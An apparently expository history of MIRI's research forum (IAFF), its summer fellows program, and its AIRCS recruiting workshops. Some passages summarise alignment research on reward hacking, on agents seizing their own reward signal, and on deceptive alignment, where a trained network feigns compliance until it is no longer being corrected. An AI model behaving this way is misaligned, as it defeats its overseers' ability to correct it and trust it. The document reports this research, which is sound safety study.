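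Two links that an outsider posted in December 2015 illustrate the filter. Late on the 17th, the outsider linked to a Google Drive document about updateless decision theory and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Ten minutes later, they posted another link on the same theme. On GreaterWrong (2015), a site for reading LessWrong that also holds the forum's old posts, the first link has no points or comments, and the second has four points and five comments. If the points are Likes, only the second link became public.

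### The argument over what was on topic

A few days before the opening, the administrators showed members a draft of the rules and asked for improvements. The rules allowed the topics of MIRI's research agenda and groundwork for them, such as the abstract properties of systems with goals. The version that outsiders saw excluded recent advances in AI and machine learning, logic and the philosophy of mind in general, advice on reasoning well, effective altruism, existential risk, and any subject that nobody could yet usefully put into mathematical form. When LaVictoire announced the forum on LessWrong, readers criticized two of these exclusions.

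One reader pointed out that the last rule could forbid people to discuss how to formalize something, which is much of the work in agent foundations. The reader also feared that contributors would put vague ideas into symbols to get past the moderators. LaVictoire agreed and asked for better wording. The revised list in *Welcome, new contributors!* (LaVictoire, 2015) rules out "non-technical philosophizing" instead.

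The exclusion of machine learning caused more anger. One critic was astonished that an AI safety forum would declare AI off topic, and refused to take part in what they called an "anti-rationalist ivory tower". LaVictoire replied that the forum had to be about groundwork for safety research that would hold up against machines smarter than people, and that people could discuss the latest techniques in plenty of other places. The critic answered that there was no place to discuss practical AI safety. LaVictoire changed "recent advances" to "general advances" and added that the excluded subjects were allowed when someone applied them directly to a relevant one.

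Jessica Taylor, who was taking a master's degree in AI while working for MIRI, explained that the forum would welcome a post arguing that a certain kind of neural network could or could not learn human values, but not a post about how well such networks did on standard tests. The original rule was stricter than the forum's practice, since one of the eight articles MIRI had picked out was LaVictoire's on goal stability in machine learning.

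The critic was not satisfied, because the underlying disagreement was about how to do safety research. Much of the argument concerned AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish. Much of MIRI's research dealt with ideal reasoners like this, which have unlimited computing power.

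The critic expected human-level AI within 10 to 15 years and thought time spent on such models was probably wasted, since real systems would not resemble them and were more likely to be a patchwork of special techniques. The critic also argued that practice and theory had advanced together in the history of engineering, and that theorists had often explained devices that already worked. Another reader added that Charles Babbage had designed a computer a century before Alan Turing's theory, and that Konrad Zuse had built one for practical purposes. The critic suggested that MIRI study something like an advertising system that shows whisky ads to alcoholics. Learning to keep even a simple system within its makers' values would do good immediately and might teach something about the larger problem. The critic thought a theory that ignored practicalities would be useless until it was nearly finished.

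Taylor accepted part of this. Practical algorithms influenced much of her own work, and she thought a small-scale experiment in learning values would be on topic. But she defended starting with the unbounded problem of how to make an AI safe given unlimited computing power. If nobody could solve that, it was hard to say much about making one safe on a real computer. She compared this to software, where a programmer can rely on what a component does without knowing how it works. Similarly, a theorist might prove that a design is safe as long as its learning component predicts well enough, and leave others to build that component. She also argued that a method that worked on existing systems could fail in a much more capable one, which would face situations unlike any in its training.

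Another defender of MIRI quoted a paper by Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard to make a different case for AIXI, that its exact definition lets researchers prove things about agents like it. For example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown in 2011 that some of these agents would seize control of their own reward signal. Similarly, rats in the 1950s that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains did so until they stopped eating.

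Since 2015, the critic has turned out to be mostly right about how people would build AI. Engineers have made the strongest systems by training neural networks with more and more data and computing power, and experiment has usually led theory. These systems are less of a patchwork than the critic expected, though, because a fairly uniform method now covers a wide range of tasks. Ring and Orseau's theorem is also relevant in practice, because programs trained by trial and error often find ways to score highly without doing what their designers wanted. Engineers did not need the theorem to notice this problem, but the theorem suggests that greater intelligence alone would not fix it.

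Taylor's argument depends on the results for ideal agents carrying over to real ones, and by 2018 MIRI had little evidence that they did. According to a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished in 2016, half of MIRI's researchers would now work on an agenda based on machine learning, while the other half continued with agent foundations. Taylor helped lead the new work, so she evidently did not see the two approaches as rivals. Open Philanthropy examined five of what MIRI considered its best results of 2015 and 2016, all on agent foundations. It had strong reservations about the research and found it especially hard to evaluate, but recommended a grant of $500,000 for other reasons.

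The critic and MIRI's defenders also disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. One defender thought the most likely date was about 2070. The critic replied that by then people would have had decades to enhance their own minds, so nobody would need to worry about falling behind the machines. There is time to begin with theory if AI arrives in 2070, but a program that helps only when complete is much harder to justify if AI is 10 or 15 years away. Taylor agreed that partial solutions would be worth having in case the critic was right, though she did not know a good way to produce them.

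### Short notes, digests and refutations

On the forum, a tentative idea or an open problem counted as finished work, whereas a journal would have required a solution first. Fallenstein's welcome post described one idea, for a system that predicts the world without manipulating its human operators, as having "some known issues and probably more not-yet-known ones", and the post that followed had a question mark in its title. In December 2015 Taylor posted "A sketch of a value-learning sovereign", and Garrabrant posted a short statement of an open problem, which drew eight comments.

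In the week the forum opened, Taylor, Fallenstein and LaVictoire each wrote a digest to help people who had missed months of such notes catch up. The digests explained and linked to earlier work on the forum and elsewhere. Taylor's covered reflective oracles, Fallenstein's corrigibility, and LaVictoire's updateless decision theory and the logic of provability. MIRI highlighted them in its *April 2015 newsletter* (2015). Two interns, Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman, spent part of 2015 tidying up older results, some of which also went on the forum.

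Researchers also published their failures. Eisenstat disproved Garrabrant's conjecture about short proofs and counterfactuals, then disproved the revised version, and MIRI cited both refutations in its review of the year. Benson-Tilsen used a forum post to help work out which kinds of self-trust are possible and which are not. Journals seldom print short notes on why an idea does not work, but such notes can save a small group months by showing its members which approaches others have tried.

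MIRI treated forum posts as research output. When asked how MIRI measured its own success, Soares listed forum posts along with papers. MIRI's newsletters announced new posts under "research updates". The Future of Life Institute's copy of *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter* (2016) lists three, one of them an index to earlier posts on decision theory. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) gives forum-style posts by Taylor and Ryan Carey as examples of its work on machine learning.

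This way of working also left some results without formal publication. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, described Vanessa Kosoy's "optimal estimators", a theory of how to estimate the answers to mathematical questions, as a large separate body of work on logical uncertainty. The theory had no official publication, so most people would have to read it on the forum. He called Kosoy's results, Fallenstein's work on fair decision problems, and findings about counterfactuals by Garrabrant, Eisenstat, LaVictoire and two others "formally unpublished". People inside the group could use all of this at once. Academics who wanted to cite it, or to know whether a referee had checked the proofs, had much less to go on, although reaching academics was one reason for leaving LessWrong.

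### Reflective oracles, from post to paper

Some posts led to papers. The clearest example is the theory of reflective oracles, imaginary devices that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used to solve an old problem in game theory. The theory began with the first item on Fallenstein's list of planned posts, a way to describe ideal agents in a world containing equally powerful agents.

An agent of this kind runs into a paradox when it tries to predict an equally powerful agent. Suppose a device answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than one half?" A program could ask the device this question about its own output, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Whether the device always says yes or always says no, it is wrong, because the program does the opposite of what the device predicts.

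Fallenstein solved this with an idea from game theory, the mixed strategy, which is a choice made at random with fixed odds. A reflective oracle must say yes if the probability is above one half and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly one half. If the oracle said yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should have said no. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and a random answer is allowed. Similarly, in the children's game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both players must choose heads half the time to avoid being exploited. The general theory allows any probability in place of one half, and an argument similar to the standard proof that every finite game has an equilibrium shows that one oracle can handle all programs at once.

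Fallenstein began posting on this in 2014, and Taylor's digest collected the results in March 2015. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano published the theory later that year, with a shorter version at a logic conference. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor published a second paper on the next item on Fallenstein's original list, a variant of AIXI that can reason about a world containing others like itself. The solution to the game theory problem followed in 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*. In less than two years, the idea had gone from a post for people who already knew the background to a result that game theorists could recognize as their own problem.

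The forum probably deserves only part of the credit, since Fallenstein, Soares, Taylor and Christiano were already in close contact and would have worked together anyway. The forum let them post each step before they had a paper, so others could read the work in the meantime. Taylor later showed that reflective oracles do not readily solve the related problem of finding a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

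### How many people used it

According to Bourgon, MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 top-level posts in 2015, between two and three a week. The number was high for a research team that grew from three people to six during the year, partly because MIRI began paying its research associates, who worked on its problems from elsewhere. The associates included Demski, Kosoy, Benson-Tilsen, Stuart Armstrong and, until he joined the staff, Garrabrant, all of whom contributed to the forum.

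GreaterWrong's listing for 11 to 23 December 2015 gives an idea of the forum's ordinary activity. It shows one post each by the members Taylor, Kosoy, Demski and Garrabrant, and the two links from the outsider. These six items have 32 comments, almost half of them on Taylor's sketch. During the same days, one LessWrong thread about the banning of a user drew 218 comments. A reader of Fallenstein's welcome post had predicted that replies would be slow because mathematics takes a long time to read, and had urged contributors not to get discouraged.

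Nobody seems to have published a count of IAFF's active authors, but the recurring names suggest perhaps one or two dozen regular contributors, most of them employed or paid by MIRI or already known to it. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) reports about two thousand posts by several hundred researchers in the Alignment Forum's first three years. That is roughly five times as many posts per year as IAFF had in 2015. The Alignment Forum covered all of AI alignment, and the field had grown, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either site worked.

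### Why it closed

In 2014 Fallenstein called the forum's software "fairly minimal and a little rough around the edges", and LaVictoire repeated the description when the forum opened. They put the code online and asked for help. A newcomer who asked under LaVictoire's welcome post which formatting the site supported learned that the answer was behind a help button and then another link. Each problem was small, but MIRI had hired mathematicians, and the time they spent on things like the login page was taken from research.

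In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Raymond Arnold (2018) wrote that the site needed replacing because it had become hard to maintain, it was difficult to bring in new researchers, and its scope was too narrow. Agent foundations was one of several approaches to alignment, and he thought people working on different approaches should be talking to one another. Arnold was on the team that had rebuilt LessWrong. The team had spent several months discussing with the people behind IAFF whether a new forum could run on LessWrong's software.

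The plan reversed two of MIRI's decisions from 2015. Machine learning research would be on topic, as the critic had wanted, and everything on the new forum would also appear on LessWrong, where newcomers could comment without waiting for approval. MIRI had separated its research from LessWrong to make it easier for academics to approach, but this also cut the research off from the site where many of MIRI's own researchers had started.

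Some contributors missed features of the old site. One who used many mathematical symbols explained that IAFF posts were plain text, which let them write in an ordinary mathematical editor, paste the result in, and later copy large parts into a paper. The new editor hid the source, and formulas copied from one place to another stayed linked, so changing one silently changed the other. The developers soon added a way to write in plain text.

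The trial version of the Alignment Forum launched on 10 July 2018 and the finished one on 29 October, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, said that IAFF would shut down over the following weeks. His team copied all its posts to the new site, redirected the old addresses there, and emailed past contributors about what would happen to their work. The two links from December 2015 still appear under the name "IAFF-User-111", presumably because the person who posted them never replied.

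## The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, 2015 to 2019

Most regular contributors to MIRI's forum already worked for MIRI or knew its staff. To find and train new researchers, MIRI paid CFAR to run the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP). The program took place every year from 2015 to 2019 and was called the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) in 2018. It combined CFAR's classes on reasoning with an introduction to MIRI's research and a few days of joint work on open problems.

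### The first program, in July 2015

By the end of 2014, CFAR had workshops that people enjoyed, but it could not yet show that they did much for the problems its founders cared about most. Its main goal for 2015 was to create what it called a "minimum strategic product", a program that sometimes made people capable or motivated enough to start working on an important problem that was short of talent. Research at MIRI seemed to qualify. Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in May 2015, thought that if any one of its researchers had not joined, the team would most likely have been smaller, because nobody was available to replace them.

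Salamon announced the program in late April, little more than two months before it began. The organizers admitted that it was a last-minute idea and that many people would already have summer plans. They went ahead because AI risk had become more respectable over the previous year, which made it easier to interest mathematicians and allowed CFAR to run such a program without putting off the wide audience it wanted to reach. At first they would commit to it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They interviewed applicants and looked for mathematical talent and knowledge but set no formal requirements, and they expected people with different backgrounds to teach one another. The program was free, and participants in serious need could get help with travel costs.

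The program ran from 7 to 26 July 2015, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR (2017) describes it in its case studies as a training program that CFAR ran and MIRI funded. The $111,757 grant to CFAR that the Future of Life Institute recommended that month almost certainly did not pay for the program. The project summary in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, describes a workshop for AI students planned for 2016. The institute was due to pay the grant on 1 September 2015, after the program had ended, and CFAR's plans for 2016 listed the students' workshop separately from the second MSFP.

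A mathematician who defended the program on LessWrong implied that it had cost less than $100,000. The program also took up much of CFAR's 2015. The staff had to write a lot of new material and learn to teach it, and they dropped most of their other goals for the year. Probably in part because of the program, CFAR also ran fewer main workshops, and its net income from them fell by about $107,000.

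### Sixteen days in 2016

MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) described the next program as a smaller and more focused version of the first. The program began on 19 June, two days after MIRI's colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ended. The 14 attendees included startup founders, undergraduates and assistant professors.

Participants started with a four-day CFAR retreat, where they learned techniques such as double crux, and then had a day off. MIRI's researchers then taught their research agenda for two days. For the next three days, participants and staff worked together on open problems, much as they would at a MIRI research workshop, before taking another day off.

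During the last three days, participants practiced forecasting in the style of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had run large tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events and were scored for accuracy. They also discussed the "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would. MIRI thought AI safety needed this habit because a capable system searching for ways to achieve its goal may find the one loophole its designers missed. Participants spent the remaining time talking individually with MIRI's researchers and planning further research.

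MIRI said the program's main purpose was to develop computer scientists' problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions and give them a crash course in its research. Only three days, the length of an ordinary workshop, were set aside for research, so it would have been unreasonable to expect many results. The program also let MIRI assess people it might hire or work with. MIRI had found staff through the 2015 program, and its invitation described the 2016 one as a retreat where its staff and potential collaborators could get to know each other. An employer can learn much more about someone from two weeks of classes, meals and joint work than from a three-day workshop.

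### Larger and more mathematical, 2017 to 2019

MIRI and CFAR received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the share of applicants they could admit fell from 40% to less than 18%. It isn't clear how much of the increase in applications came from the new name, from MIRI's heavier spending on recruitment that year, or from growing interest in AI safety.

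The 2018 program lasted 18 days and included MIRI's summer interns. Its stated goal, in *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, was to help participants make progress on the AI alignment problem. The organizers aimed to improve participants' skills in four areas: CFAR's general reasoning techniques, clear thinking about confusing philosophical questions, forecasting the development of AI, and technical research. Participants took crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory and reflection (how a system reasons about itself). MIRI found the program more mathematical than the 2017 one, and thought it did more than earlier programs to explore alignment problems in depth and start lasting collaborations.

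The fifth program ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Applications closed at the end of March, and successful applicants heard in April. Participants had to stay on site throughout and have no major outside deadlines during the program.

The teaching had changed too. In 2018 the forecasting material came from books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential argument that AI much smarter than people could be disastrous. In 2019 the organizers wanted participants to know where leading researchers disagreed and how each side defended its view. This prepared them better for research, since a newcomer who has heard only one side can't tell which of its assumptions are doubtful. The organizers also put more emphasis on what MIRI called "deconfusion", thinking about a puzzling subject until one can ask precise questions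 about it.

The 2019 program was mainly for people interested in "embedded agency". Garrabrant and Demski gave this name in 2018 to the problem they saw behind all of agent foundations, which is that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The robot that must predict its own choice before booking a charging slot faces this problem. By then MIRI and CFAR were running separate, shorter workshops for computer scientists, so MSFP could concentrate on mathematics.

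There was no sixth program. In June 2020, during the pandemic, CFAR's staff took a sabbatical from running workshops.

### The writing days

On 10 July 2018, near the end of the program, all the participants had the day to write up ideas they had been thinking about and post them on the Alignment Forum, whose trial version opened that day. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 resulting posts. MIRI had tried the same method on a smaller scale at its workshop in May 2015.

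Many posts made a single point. Joar Skalse argued that two agents can have the same source code and still pursue different goals. For example, two copies of a program that each try to gather resources for themselves will compete. This matters for the prisoner's dilemma between copies, where it is easy to assume wrongly that identical programs have the same goal.

Linda Linsefors wrote two posts, one on a repeated version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle and one titled "Probability is fake, frequency is real". In the puzzle, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first time. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer one half, because the coin was fair and she has learned nothing new. Others answer one third,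 because if the experimenters repeat this 1,000 times, they will wake her about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. Both sides agree that half of tosses land heads and a third of wakings follow heads. They disagree only about which frequency to call "probability", and someone who shares the view in Linsefors's title can say that this question has no further answer. An AI system that people can copy or restart may be in Sleeping Beauty's position, which makes the puzzle relevant to agent foundations.

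Another post, "Complete Class: Consequentialist Foundations", gave a reason to use probabilities at all. Suppose tomorrow will be either wet or dry. Plan A pays 10 if it is wet and nothing if it is dry, plan B pays the reverse, and plan C pays 4 either way. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B pays 5 on average whatever the weather, so nobody should choose C. No probability of rain makes C the best plan either, because A is worth at least 5 if rain is at least 50% likely, and B is worth more than 5 if it is less likely. The complete class theorem generalizes this. Under suitable conditions, any decision rule that no alternative beats in every case is the best choice for some assignment of probabilities. An agent that cares only about results therefore has reason to act as if it had probabilities.

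The next writing day was 22 August 2019. Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019) and MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) list at least five posts by John Wentworth, which suggests that some people came with ideas nearly ready. In "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction" he argued that any logical inductor can be described as a market, the converse of what Garrabrant and his colleagues had shown.

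Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked with Ramana Kumar on which decision procedures to build into AI systems, described a problem he called commitment races. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first, and if both do it at once, they crash. Agents that predict each other well might face similar pressure to commit themselves before they have thought about the consequences. This complicates updateless decision theory, which relies on imagined advance commitments, because someone has to decide how much the agent should have thought about before making them.

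Readers seem to have noticed the 2019 posts more than the 2018 ones. The first six posts on the 2018 list have a median score of 12 points from readers' votes, and the first seven on the 2019 list, excluding Pace's announcement, have a median of 53. The difference may only be because the site had more readers by then.

The writing days taught newcomers that they could publish a rough idea after a day's work. MIRI itself was becoming less open, and by 2018 it kept new research private by default. Even Garrabrant, who led its work on agent foundations, had underestimated how much of that year's research would stay unpublished.

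### The origin of *Risks from Learned Optimization*

The best-known paper connected to the program is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant. It brought a question from agent foundations, what goals an agent really has, into machine learning.

Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens if the trained network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or actions and picks the one that scores best by its own standard. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because its optimization happens one level below the training process. This standard, the "mesa-objective", may differ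 from the loss. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a loss that matches what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the loss.

Hubinger illustrated the inner problem in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP (2021). Engineers train a network on small mazes, with a green arrow marking the end of each, and reward it for getting there. Then they give it larger mazes and put the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may get lost, which is a harmless failure. It may find its way to the end, as the engineers wanted. Or it may navigate expertly to the arrow, because that is the goal it learned. Tests on the original mazes could not have revealed this problem, because the arrow was always at the end.

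Filan asked why the definition of an optimizer should depend on what happens inside a network, when training mostly selects for behavior and nobody understands the insides very well. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem with the way people train networks. But a network that searches for plans and one that follows rules of thumb can behave identically in training and differently afterward. To predict which of them training will produce, one has to ask which is simpler or easier for training to find. He expected search to have an advantage, because it is a fairly simple procedure that works in many situations.

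Filan also asked why engineers can't just train a network on the situations it will meet in use. Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, so a network always meets something slightly new. Engineers can keep training it after release, but they can correct a mistake only after the network has made it, which doesn't help if the mistake is irreversible.

In the worst case he described, deceptive alignment, the network wants to reach the arrow but knows that training will change it if it goes there. So it goes to the end of the maze until nobody is correcting it. It has the same reason to resist correction as the agents in MIRI's work on corrigibility. The paper left open whether training tends to produce such networks, and Hubinger's argument that search is simple makes this plausible at most.

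The 2018 summer program probably helped bring together Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant, who wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (June 2019), though the evidence is circumstantial. Skalse posted on that year's writing day. Hubinger was a MIRI research intern, and MIRI's summer interns attended the program. MIRI described van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse as outside collaborators and said that the program had started collaborations of this kind. The paper also thanks Linsefors, another participant, for comments. Garrabrant and Demski were already citing it in *Embedded Agency*, under the working title "The Inner Alignment Problem", less than a year before its release. None of this proves that the idea came from the program, and Garrabrant, who was on MIRI's staff, could have introduced the others another way.

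### Hires, and whether the training helped

In 2016 MIRI said it had found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the 2015 program. The full-time researcher was evidently Garrabrant. The mathematician who defended the program thought that several other participants would have been good hires if MIRI had had more money and staff. That does not fit well with Soares's view that MIRI was mainly short of talent. Hubinger, who wrote a post on the 2019 writing day, was a research fellow at MIRI by 2021, but he had already been an intern there.

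When Garrabrant came to the program, he had a year of graduate school left, was already a contractor for MIRI, and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral position in combinatorics. He told CFAR that the program made him commit to MIRI and rush to finish his doctorate in five months. Without it, he guessed, he would most likely have joined MIRI about half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc. So the program's most likely effect on its most successful participant was to bring him to MIRI six months early. Those months were valuable because he discovered logical induction during them.

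Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* shows how much the value of such hires depends on one's view of the research. When deciding on the 2016 grant to CFAR, Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that recruiting researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. They substantially lowered that estimate after evaluating MIRI's work, though they remained very unsure.

The program's organizers also disagreed with some participants about whether CFAR's classes had made anyone a better researcher. Soares called the first program a "resounding success", but one participant thought this too strong and was not sure that anybody had gained new skills. In this participant's view, people had learned new ideas, used skills they already had, come around to various opinions and made friends, which was more than enough to explain the hires.

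Soares replied that he did not claim to have improved even the median participant. He had expected the program to nudge a few people slightly toward AI safety. He considered it a great success if it turned at least one very talented person into a researcher who would not otherwise have become one, and he believed it had. A critic joked that CFAR would have trouble advertising a workshop on the promise that one person in the room would benefit. This criticism does not apply to the program, since MIRI was paying for researchers and the participants paid nothing. But it does show that the hires are weak evidence of what CFAR taught the other participants.

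CFAR's case studies contain the best evidence for the training. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic who became a research associate at MIRI, had assumed that he needed several more years of education before he could contribute, but at the program he realized that he did not have to wait for permission. He also credited several of CFAR's techniques, including double crux, with improving his research. Garrabrant said that he now spent more time thinking about how he did research and had formed long-term collaborations with people he would not otherwise have approached. Eric Bruylant described the attitude at CFAR as "the exact opposite of learned helplessness". Through someone he met while in the area for the program, he also heard about Arbital, an online platform for discussing complicated subjects that he went on to help build.

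These accounts are sincere, but CFAR chose whom to include, and all three men were interested in AI safety before they came. Many of the benefits they describe are confidence, encouragement and contacts, which the skeptical participant would not have denied. Soares estimated that 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output came from the personal effectiveness its staff had gained from all their dealings with CFAR. MIRI had six research fellows, so that is the work of about half a person. That would be a good result for a few weeks of classes, but it is one director's guess about people who had volunteered for the training.

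It is hard to judge the program's effect by comparing it with MIRI's short introductory workshops of summer 2015, which concentrated on the mathematics, because nobody assigned people to the events at random and some, like Garrabrant, went to both. On the available evidence, the program mainly found people already close to the field, introduced them to each other and persuaded them to start sooner. CFAR's classes probably helped persuade them, but there is much less reason to think the classes made people better at mathematics or at choosing problems.

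## Workshops for computer scientists and the hiring of engineers, 2018 to 2020

The summer program suited mathematicians, but MIRI could take on only a few of them. Researchers in agent foundations had to choose their own problems, and Soares later explained that MIRI needed new staff who shared its taste in problems very closely. In December 2017 MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and stop there.

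To find engineers, MIRI and CFAR started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of free residential workshops that ran from February 2018 to early 2020.

### Why MIRI wanted programmers

In 2017 MIRI began a new set of research projects, which Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, traced to ideas that he, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had developed. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Networks trained this way can be very capable, but people can't easily tell how they reach their answers or what goals they have picked up. MIRI wanted a method that would work on as wide a range of problems, even if more slowly, and produce systems that people could understand from the start. It also wanted to run computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tested this way.

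The researchers planned to build software systems that would test their intuitions, see what went wrong and try again, and Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could speed this up. Previously MIRI had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. He was looking for people about as good as a top Google programmer, but they did not need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. The purpose of the research had not changed, and he warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't like the new work either.

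MIRI could also afford to grow. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum had given it $1.01 million in 2017, and a second gave $1.02 million in 2018. Soares was in a hurry because many people at MIRI were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing.

MIRI now kept most new results private, which Soares expected to make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers. Workshops partly solved this problem, since people who could not read the research could still spend several days with those doing it.

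### Haskell and Edward Kmett

MIRI wrote much of its new code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians and logicians. Haskell programs consist mainly of functions in the mathematical sense, which always give the same output for the same input. Every function has a type that describes its input and output, and the computer checks that the types fit together before it runs the program.

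A function that sorts numbers, for example, has the type "takes a list of numbers, returns a list of numbers". The check will catch a function that returns a word by mistake, but not one that returns the list unsorted. Some languages have "dependent types", which can also specify that the returned list is in order and contains exactly the original numbers. The computer then accepts the function only if the programmer supplies a proof that it always returns such a list. Writing programs like this is close to proving theorems. MIRI wanted people with experience of dependent types, and thought functional programmers, who use languages like Haskell, were especially well suited to its research.

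Its most prominent recruit from this group was Edward Kmett, whom it hired in November 2018. Kmett maintained a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on and had popularized "lenses". A Haskell program does not change data in place, so to correct the street in a customer's address it has to build a new address and then a new customer record. A lens is a reusable description of how to read or replace one part of a larger structure. A programmer can combine a lens for the address in a customer record with a lens for the street in an address to get a lens for the street in the customer record.

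Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, initially paid for Kmett's position. According to MIRI (2018), Kmett would divide his time between recruiting and his own project, a language and tools for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI admired the project but did not count it as part of its core research. Kmett later explained that some of his work needed too much outside feedback to suit MIRI's private projects, but that he helped with those when he had relevant experience.

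He also attended eight to ten AIRCS workshops in a little over a year. He was well known among functional programmers and did not want to give them a wrong impression of MIRI, so he used the workshops to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked with people like him.

### What happened at a workshop

The workshops took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast half an hour's walk from the Pacific. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. Participants met at its Berkeley office and drove two hours to the house, where they stayed for four or five days, usually in shared rooms.

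Participants spent the mornings and afternoons in talks, classes, discussions and walks, with games, a night hike or more conversation in the evenings. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes the material as a mixture of reasoning techniques, loosely similar to CFAR's, and topics related to AI risk, such as forecasting, different researchers' views of where the technical problems lie, and possible research directions. Sessions lasted a little over an hour, and the staff repeated each one for several small groups so that everybody could join in.

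CFAR had tried an earlier version of the idea in September 2016, when it used a grant from the Future of Life Institute to run "CFAR for ML" (machine learning). That event was most of an ordinary CFAR workshop followed by a day of discussion about AI alignment. Salamon said that AIRCS spent more of its time on AI risk and the mistakes people make when they think about it. AIRCS was also smaller, with about 15 participants instead of 23, which left more room for individual conversations.

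Buck Shlegeris ran the recruiting. Before joining MIRI's research staff, he was the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Soares wrote that the workshops were open only to people Shlegeris considered "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar", but that they had a wider purpose than hiring for MIRI. One workshop also included several mathematicians, and an economist was invited to the series.

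### Hires, interns and retraining grants

MIRI held eight workshops in 2018. By its own count, one participant from that year joined it full time, four became interns, about ten had good prospects of joining within a year, and several others went to work for other safety organizations. The full-time recruit was Ben Weinstein-Raun, formerly a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation. James Payor, a programmer who had studied at MIT and won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, also joined that year, according to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018).

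Internships gave MIRI and potential hires longer than a workshop to decide whether to work together. Six interns spent ten weeks at MIRI in the summer of 2018, and three more came later in the year. The summer group worked mostly on agent foundations, especially self-trust. MIRI (2018) also mentions work on decision theory that built on Demski's posts about the complete class theorem. MIRI hired one of the interns, Evan Hubinger, the following year.

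MIRI spent about $170,000 on nine internships averaging two and a half months, or roughly $7,500 per intern per month. It raised the pay to attract people with engineering skills, who had well-paid alternatives. By the time MIRI published its review of 2018, it wanted to hire three of the nine and had made offers to two.

Shlegeris also chose who received money from the AI Safety Retraining Program, which Open Philanthropy had funded with $150,000. The program let programmers and other technical people leave their jobs for three to six months to study, in the hope that they would then work on AI safety full time, at MIRI or elsewhere in the field. It had no formal application process. MIRI made two grants in 2018, totaling $54,000. One went to Carroll Wainwright, who became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other organizations together on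 AI policy.

In December 2017 MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent about $3.75 million and $6 million. Part of the extra money in 2018 went on a new office and on raises for staff who had been working for well below market pay, and much of the rest paid for AIRCS. When Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years, Good Ventures, the foundation that funded many of Open Philanthropy's grants, listed internships and workshops for computer scientists among MIRI's planned activities.

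There were eight more workshops in 2019. MIRI added eight research staff in 2018 and 2019, one of them on a six-month trial. A ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. The other recruits included Jeremy Schlatter, a former engineer at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy, who had studied physics and philosophy and worked at a data science company. MIRI told donors that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS. It planned to hold ten workshops in 2020 and to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

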